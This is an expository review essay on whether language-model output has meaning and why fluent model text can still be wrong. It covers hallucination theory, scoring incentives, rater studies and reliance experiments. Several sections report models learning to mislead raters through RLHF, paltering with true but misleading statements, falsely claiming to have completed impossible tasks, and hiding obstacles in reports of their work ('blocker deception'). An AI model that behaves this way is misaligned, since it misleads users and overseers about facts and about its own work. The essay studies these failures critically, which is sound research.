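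Raters are the weak point because they can reward only what they believe or like. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which people often preferred a convincing answer that supported a mistaken user. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that something can have a function and still perform it badly, as when an animal often reacts to predators that aren't there. This reply addresses the worry about accuracy, but not the suspicion that training gave the model the function of pleasing people. Feedback from running a program avoids this problem, but the model learns mostly about programs from it.

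Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the fullest recent defence of the sceptical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They accept much of externalism but argue that Luke still needs an intention. Saul Kripke, whose work is the main source of externalism, held that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Cappelen and Dever also quote this condition in *Making AI Intelligible*, but they propose that an artificial system could do without it and refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information it received in training.

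Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue from ambiguity. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention decides which. They say nothing in a language model could decide this, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) in either sense. As stated, this is wrong about how transformers work. A token starts with the same vector everywhere, but each layer then adjusts the vector to reflect the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain how this lets a model distinguish "racket" meaning a noise from "racket" meaning the one used in tennis. The model's internal states can therefore differ between the two meanings, though it doesn't follow that the model intends either.

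A better argument uses a hypothetical language called English\*, whose sentences have the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, a model would learn the same parameters from either language, so its states could not reflect what the words mean. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a model's internal states determine meaning by themselves. An externalist has an answer, because Putnam described much the same situation with people. On his Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different substance. People there have the same beliefs about it as people on Earth had about water before anyone knew the chemistry, but their word "water" refers to the other substance. If identical minds can refer to different things, models with identical parameters may be able to as well.

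### The doctor's instructions

A language model that intends nothing could still produce meaningful sentences, unless sentences get their meaning from the intentions of whoever produces them. Stone and Stojnić deny that they do. In one of their examples, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor is thinking of a patient called Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch has stopped. The nurse gives the drug to Jane at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. In another example, the doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to the nurse by mistake. If the nurse then carries out a test on a patient, it would be strange to say that the message only seemed to have a meaning.

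Similarly, someone who means to say "racket" but says "bat" by a slip of the tongue has still said "bat". Stone and Stojnić conclude that the meaning of a sentence is public. It depends on conventions and on where the words came from, and can differ from what the speaker had in mind.

They add that critics of chatbots need this kind of meaning too. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that were not in the essays. Anyone who calls that output false is treating it as a set of statements with this kind of meaning.

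Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers attribute "ersatz meaning" to a model's output by, in effect, pretending that a competent speaker produced it. We can then call the output false on its most natural interpretation, which is all that Guinzburg's complaint requires. The doctor examples are also less decisive than they look, because the doctor did intend to say something in English, and so did the person who said "bat". Such cases show that words can mean something other than what the speaker intended, but not that they can mean something without any intention.

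Stone and Stojnić's stronger argument is about where the words come from. If a wave leaves marks in the sand that spell "Spain", their shape has nothing to do with the English language. A language model's use of the word "Spain" depends on patterns it learned from people writing about Spain. This distinguishes the model from the ants, though whether it is enough for meaning is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they write.

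This matters less to a reader than the word "illusion" suggests. Someone who takes GPT-3's sentence to say that Utkin sat in parliament has read it correctly, whether its meaning is real or ersatz, but would be mistaken to assume that a person looked this up or stands behind it. The illusion Bender and colleagues describe is therefore best understood as one about the author, which is also why they ask whether anyone is accountable for the truth of the output.

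### Why meaning does not settle reliability

Settling the debate about meaning wouldn't tell us whether to believe a model, though people on both sides sometimes treat it as if it would. A meaningful statement can still be false, as Luke's message is. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about language models, GPT-3 may have referred to the real Utkin and still got his career wrong.

Machine text could lack meaning and still be reliable. In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. They hold that the answer has no meaning but that the user can still learn something true from it. People similarly rely on a thermometer, which intends nothing, because they know how well such instruments perform. So even if the parrot argument is sound, it is not evidence that a model makes many errors, nor do good test results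 give evidence that its words refer.

Whether the text has meaning is still disputed. Either way, fluency alone does not show that the text is reliable, as the Utkin biography made clear. To judge reliability, a user needs to know how the system performs on similar questions or have a way to check the answer.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word *epistemia* for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer and the comparison never takes place. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say explicitly that epistemia doesn't depend on error rates and persists even when a system is accurate.

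Quattrociocchi and colleagues start from token-by-token generation, which they describe as a walk on a graph. No step in this process separates true continuations from false ones. They then divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in a situation to weighing values, and match each with a stage in the model. They find a "fault line" at every stage. For example, people perceive a scene, while a model splits a string into tokens. People can also notice that they don't know something and withhold judgment, but a model must always produce output. They think that letting a model search documents or use tools makes its answers more convincing without making it an evaluator.

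Some of these claims are too strong. The rule for drawing a token does not depend on truth, but training can make true answers more likely, and rewarding correct answers does so. A model must produce some text, but that text can be a refusal to answer. The claim that language models lack any representation of the world is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Dallas and on the coordinates of cities.

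In *Beyond Epistemia* (July 2026), Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but argue that it rests on the wrong comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, colleagues, institutions and a stake in the outcome with a model stripped of its documents, its interface and the people who review its output. Much of the gap they find comes from this setup. People also mistake correlations for causes and express too much confidence. Human knowledge is often reliable because of written records, replication and criticism by others, and a person working alone has none of these. Cabitza and Colombo also reject the way Quattrociocchi and colleagues match stages of human thought with stages of model processing. They think comparing splitting text into tokens with perceiving a scene is as odd as comparing the pen movements used to write a legal argument with the interpretation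 of that argument.

They imagine two clinicians who use the same language model. One consults only the model. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The model is no better at judging in the second case, but the clinician can trace a claim to its source and dispute it. If epistemia came from the model's architecture alone, the two arrangements should be equally bad.

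This is a good objection to the diagnosis, but it doesn't resolve the central worry. It also helps explain what is right in the claim about error rates. Someone who relies on a system because tests have shown it is accurate on similar questions has evaluated the source, though not the individual answer, and the error rate matters a great deal to them. Someone who believes an answer only because it reads well has evaluated neither. If the answer is true, they were lucky, because they would have accepted a false one just as readily.

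Neither paper reports its own experiment on these points. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't measure how often users accept an answer without evaluating it. Cabitza and Colombo don't test their second system with real clinicians, who might read the guideline passages carefully or sign without looking at them.

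## Why a model can write well and still be wrong

GPT-3 wrote grammatical sentences about Dmitry Utkin but got his year of birth wrong. Its training explains both, because almost every sentence in the training text gave it practice in English grammar, while a person's birth year may appear there once or not at all. Later training on test answers and human ratings can correct many such errors, but it can also teach a model to guess, or to sound right when it is wrong.

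### Spelling and birthdays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photos of pets to explain why a model can write well and still be wrong. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has millions of labelled photos, because cats resemble each other in ways that carry over to new photos. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, no program could learn to predict them, because nothing in a pet's appearance reveals the date. Spelling follows patterns that a language model can learn, but people's birthdays don't, so learning a million of them doesn't help the model work out the next person's.

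A language model has learned that a date nearly always follows the words "She was born on", and that dates have a regular form. It can therefore produce a well-formed date even when it has no way to determine the correct one.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Each model gave a different title and year, and all three titles were plausible for a computer scientist. DeepSeek's answer also named Harvard as the university instead of Carnegie Mellon.

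Errors have causes besides rarity. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its answers in ten trials were "2" or "3". Models receive words as tokens, in this case something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat mistakes that are common in their training text.

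### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can't be much better at generating valid statements than at recognising them. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training text, which they assume contains only valid statements, and half are random picks from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to classify a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

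err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and in the training text.

1. The model can accept an error or reject a valid statement. As the test is half errors and half valid statements, twice err_iiv equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid items it rejects.
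2. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, it must therefore generate those errors at least a tenth of the time.
3. Suppose it rejects 15% of the valid items. Then 15% of the training text consists of statements at or below the threshold, and the model must put about as much probability on such statements, give or take δ. The valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.
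4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the formula.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If δ is close to zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of the items will generate errors at least 19% of the time.

The bound says little about spelling, because models can easily tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues go further, building on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact. With a probability of at least 99%,

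err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). Suppose a fifth of the examples are single mentions and δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the model must err at least 18% of the time. With one million, the formula guarantees only about 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger.

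The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many facts are missing from it. The model doesn't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong, since it may have memorized them. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are for species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is also about a fifth.

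The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that there is one way to state each fact, and that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem applies only to random facts, and much of a biography is not random. A Russian career officer of Utkin's age quite likely fought in Chechnya, so GPT-3 could have got that right from the general pattern, but nothing in such a career indicates whether he was born in 1970 or 1971. The theorem also requires a small δ, which is a weak form of calibration. The first stage of training tends to produce a small δ, because a model with a large one could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can change δ, and GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so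 afterwards.

Some researchers conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out a proof from the theory of computation. For any computable model, a mathematician can construct a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output somewhere, however long the model trains. Kalai and colleagues object that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know". The two results are compatible because the proof Cossio describes allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as an error. The proof also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about things people ask.

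### What a guess is worth

If a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, later training could teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, and guessing still raises its average score when it is only 1% sure.

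If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model does better to decline. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. This threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests on which developers compete to state the threshold in each question's instructions, as some school examinations do. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

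OpenAI shows the effect of this with results for two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of this table give the scores per 100 questions under each of the two scoring rules.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

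By the usual scoring rule, o4-mini is slightly better, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the newer model. The newer model declined half the questions but gave up very few right answers, which suggests that most of o4-mini's extra answers were poor guesses.

This is weaker evidence that scoring causes the guessing. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence what developers choose to train for, and OpenAI built the more cautious model while most benchmarks still rewarded guesses. Testing this directly would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

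### Raters who could not check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human ratings, with a reward model standing in for the raters. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. Llama-2-7B answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choices. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF training without knowing which were which.

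| Source of reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories: general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval went largely to wrong outputs. The trained model defended its wrong answers more consistently and made up better evidence. In one case it invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. For programs, Wen and colleagues chose a reward meant to imitate how the students checked code, rather than one that came from people.

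Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the program cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models never received the stories. A model trained this way can still learn to argue well, but not to be right. The critics reran the version based on general preferences with a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, the newer model learned little, but unlike the original it did not become less accurate as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human readers or rerun the other two versions. They did find that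 the program had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

According to the critics, the original researchers considered the limited information part of the design, since real raters often lack the full facts too. That is reasonable to study, but the paper did not mention it. The readers' judgments are still good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but poor evidence that ordinary rating-based training has this effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these models improved and misled people far less often. In both studies, the result depended on whether the reward could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

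### Machine bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word *bullshit* for speech that people produce without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure this indifference in language models. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and take the probability p that it gives to "true" as its belief. Then they look at what it claims in an ordinary answer, with y = 1 if it asserts the statement and y = 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

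BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third, r is only 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that systematically asserts what it considers false also gets a low score, because it is lying in Frankfurt's sense. So does a model that sincerely reports mistaken beliefs. The index therefore measures something other than accuracy, and anyone who doubts that models have beliefs can treat it as a comparison between two kinds of output.

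Liang and colleagues used the index on a shopping assistant whose training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The customer wants a certain feature, and the assistant either has information that the cheapest product includes it, has information that the product lacks it, or has no information either way. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of the cases where it had no information and 11.8% of those where the feature was missing. Afterwards, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell which products had the feature, but its claims depended less on this. Customers were more satisfied, and over 80% of responses got the top rating.

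The training also increased paltering, Liang and colleagues' term for misleading someone with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering harmed customers' decisions more after the training than before. Because each statement is true, a reader who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong.

The experiment used small models and gave the reward before the customer could find out what the product was like. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the misleading kinds of language increased by only 8 to 10 points. Another language model did the labelling, and people who tried it agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. The claims about product features are more solid, because a feature is either in the assistant's information or it isn't. The index also has no value for a model that answers yes to every question, which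 would be an obvious case of indifference.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the stronger claim that rating-based training produces indifference to truth by design, because none of the qualities it rewards depends on an answer being true. That claim holds when raters can't check an answer, but they often can. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on ratings reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in a model's answers, and raters may well recognise these as false.

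### Warmth and hesitation

Training a model to sound friendly can make its answers less accurate even when the facts in the training examples stay the same. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a University of Oxford study, retrained five language models on friendlier versions of existing answers. The rewriting instructions called for reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, but required every factual detail to stay the same. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, as the retrained models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions and were more willing to support conspiracy theories. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when a user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

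Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained models to sound cold. These did not become less reliable in the same way, which suggests that warmth was the cause, perhaps because a model that learns to validate feelings also starts to validate claims. A friendly model can still be accurate, since a developer can train for accuracy at the same time.

Hesitant wording is not a reliable sign of care either. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by four recent models with 150 that people wrote before ChatGPT appeared. The models used about twice as many expressions that sound uncertain without identifying any evidence or specific doubt. The prompts told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may explain part of the difference. The study did not check whether the essays were accurate.

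### Error rates on general tests

An error rate should be reported with the test, the model and the conditions, as the SimpleQA results show. On that test in 2025, one small model was wrong on 26% of questions and another on 75%, while OpenAI reports that some models got nearly everything right. A model with web search can look up the answers to most short factual questions, so scores with and without search measure different abilities. Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains when search finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't help much with counting letters.

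Leading models in late 2026 are far more accurate than those two, but figures for them on the same general test with search on and off are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, assesses hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Such cases are useful for comparing models, but they can't give the error rate for ordinary questions, because users flag answers that look wrong to them and miss errors that read too well to notice. Error rates also differ in specialised fields such as law and medicine.

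### Missing images and blocked work

A model can also describe something it never received. An upload may fail, or a scanned document may contain no readable text, and the model may get no signal that anything is missing. It can often still produce a plausible summary from the user's request and perhaps a file name. OpenAI tested this by removing the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that credits Anthropic's Claude as its writer, reports the results for two OpenAI models from 2025. Without the charts, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The drop shows that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour.

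Progress since then has been uneven. The same essay reports that in an outside test GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

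These omissions differ from an error such as a wrong birthday because the model had the information about the missing file during the task. More training data or a better search tool would therefore not supply what the user lacks. Every sentence in the model's account of its work may be true, and the user could still believe that the model had used the file.

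## Whether good writing makes people believe errors

A false sentence does little harm if readers notice that it's false, but most readers would miss GPT-3's errors about Utkin. They might have accepted a clumsy version just as readily, so the example doesn't show that good writing made the errors believable. To measure the effect of the writing, a researcher has to change how easy a text is to read while keeping its claims the same. Psychologists did this with single sentences long before chatbots existed, and other researchers have since tried it with chatbot answers.

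### The truth effect

*Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to read. It can vary while the wording stays the same. A sentence feels easier on a second reading, and harder in yellow type on a white page.

People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes the standard experiment. Participants read a list of true and false statements, then later rate the truth of some of these mixed with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues put the difference at about d = 0.50, or half the typical spread of the scores, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. The effect is much larger when experimenters don't tell participants how many statements in the first list are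 true, and chatbot users rarely know how many of the statements they read are true.

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but people may also remember it and assume they read it somewhere reliable. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied how easy statements were to read without repeating them. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects judgments of truth even when people have not seen a statement before. If that is right, clear prose should also make statements seem more true. But the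 difference between the easier and harder statements was small, at about d = 0.13.

The effect of visual contrast on judgments of truth may also be less dependable than it seemed. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies with statements in high and low contrast. They also tested an earlier finding that a sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements makes the easy ones seem true. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make them easier, but neither the contrast nor the switch affected judgments of truth. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect of colour contrast looked weaker than psychologists had thought. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the effect of repetition as very robust and the results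 for visual contrast as mixed.

The best-supported finding is therefore about repetition, and neither repetition nor colour contrast is a close substitute for good writing. A well-written paragraph is easy to follow, but it also gives reasons and puts events in order, which readers may take as signs that the writer knows the subject. A study that used thirty-two sentences about cities can't measure how much those signs add to readers' belief.

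### When polish was evidence

According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the usual explanation of the truth effect is that people have learned from experience to associate ease of processing with truth. This may have been a reasonable lesson to draw from human writing, because people who are careful with their prose are often careful with their facts too.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the claims someone reads are true, and that 80% of the true claims are polished but only 20% of the false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 700 are true, and 560 of those are polished. Of the 300 false claims, 60 are polished. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in light of the evidence, a polished claim is true in 560 cases out of 620:

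P(true | polished) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

Only 140 of the 380 unpolished claims (37%) are true. A reader who believed the polished claims and doubted the rest would usually be right.

Now suppose that a language model writes the 1,000 claims and polishes 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Of the 800 polished claims, 560 are true and 240 are false, so 70% are true. Unpolished claims are also true 70% of the time, so polish doesn't help a reader tell which claims are true. A reader who trusts polished claims as much as before will be 90% sure of them, though only 70% are true.

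How strongly polish counts in a claim's favor depends on the ratio of the rate of polish among true claims to the rate among false ones, which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Training could push this ratio below 1. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on readers' approval learned to defend their wrong answers more consistently. If a model polished 90% of its false claims and 80% of its true ones, polish would count slightly against a claim.

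A more accurate model raises the starting figure instead. If 95% of its claims are true and it polishes true and false ones equally, a polished claim is 95% likely to be true, and the old habit makes the reader a little too cautious. But the polish still doesn't help the reader find the false 5%.

People can unlearn the habit of associating ease with truth, at least in a laboratory. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) describes two experiments in which participants were taught to associate ease with falsehood. They had more trouble learning this when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. To learn it at all, people have to find out which of the easy statements were false, and chatbot users often never do.

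### Fluent errors and curt facts

In 2026, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared a fluent chatbot with a curt one, each with and without errors. They screened participants for their knowledge of *The Lord of the Rings*. Users rated the fluent chatbot with errors just as highly as the curt one without errors, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The result suggests that users noticed the errors. If fluent language raised the ratings and errors made no difference, the fluent chatbot with errors should have scored higher than the curt, correct one. Since the two tied, the errors must have lowered the fluent chatbot's rating about as much as its style raised it. Suppose a fluent, correct chatbot scores 6, and errors and curtness each take off one point. The fluent chatbot with errors and the curt one without them then both score 5, although users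 have noticed both faults. On this reading, good writing compensated for errors without hiding them. That still matters to anyone choosing a chatbot by its ratings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports similar evidence from Penn State University, where users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was wrong.

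Older experiments give more direct evidence on whether readers notice the errors. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji assembled machine-written answers with deliberate flaws, then had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors received higher ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Many of the crowd workers probably missed the factual errors because they didn't know the facts. The raters might instead have noticed the errors and cared more about grammar, so Wu and Aji tried collecting a separate rating for each quality, including accuracy. This improved the language models' judgments, especially of accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'. If the crowd workers had seen the errors and forgiven them, asking about accuracy separately should have changed their judgments.

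Programmers reading about programming are in a better position to notice errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with answers written by people. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, because these answers were comprehensive and well phrased, and they overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

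These readers usually preferred the human answer and caught most of the misinformation, though they missed a good deal. Twelve people are too few for a precise figure. Nobody saw the same errors in worse prose, so it is unclear how much the phrasing contributed. The 52% figure is for ChatGPT in 2023, and current models are far better at programming.

Even people whose task is to look for errors can start judging answers by their form. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several language models over three rounds. They often failed to separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. This may have happened because dense answers are laborious to check. But the researchers deliberately changed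 both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so the new forms could also have caused the shift.

### Arguments for conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also argue for a false claim over several turns, which gives its user arguments to weigh as well as style. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, cite evidence that people are less gullible than many assume and that strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones do. This would protect people if false claims were harder to argue for than true ones.

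Costello and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and their prompts allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy.

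Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. It presumably wrote just as fluently under this instruction, so fluency alone can't explain how it had persuaded people before. It seems to have needed false or misleading evidence. This fits earlier research, cited by Costello and colleagues, suggesting that language models persuade mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence clearly. A participant who changes their mind because of such evidence is responding to reasons, as they should, but can't tell invented evidence from real evidence within the conversation.

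Other results were more encouraging. Very large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy than when it argued for it, and a later correction undid the effect of arguing for it. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. Conversations that argued against a conspiracy also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while those that argued for one had little effect on the posts. People's stated beliefs after talking to a chatbot are therefore an imperfect guide to what they will do.

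### Six questions about films

*Reliance* is acting on an output or adopting it as one's own answer, which a person can do without saying that they trust the system. Three researchers proposed the idea of epistemia without running an experiment of their own, and two of them, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, have since run five experiments on reliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline any question.

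In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. People without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. About a tenth of the requests to the model had failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers that the model had given earlier. The rates were then 44% for people without the model's answers and 3% for people with them.

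The next three experiments added financial stakes for some groups, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiments 2 and 3 participants could ask for the AI's answer, while in experiment 4 it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
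| 2 (812 people) | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the version of experiment 3 without stakes, people without AI declined 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and 40 wrong. People with AI declined 2, got 11 right and 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional errors, 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some people accepted a wrong suggestion over an answer they knew or could have reached.

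Participants in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the percentage of answers that are right. Without AI or stakes, calibration was very good on average, with a mean confidence of 29.6 and 28% of answers right. With AI, mean confidence was 75.9 and only 10% of answers were right. Stakes narrowed this gap only slightly. With both AI and stakes, mean confidence was 73.5 and 17% of answers were right.

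When money was at stake, people asked for the AI's answer to fewer of the six questions, on average 4.93 rather than 5.44 in experiment 2 and 4.53 rather than 5.27 in experiment 3. People with AI also got more answers right when money was at stake in all three experiments, and they declined a little more often in experiments 3 and 4. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no sign of this.

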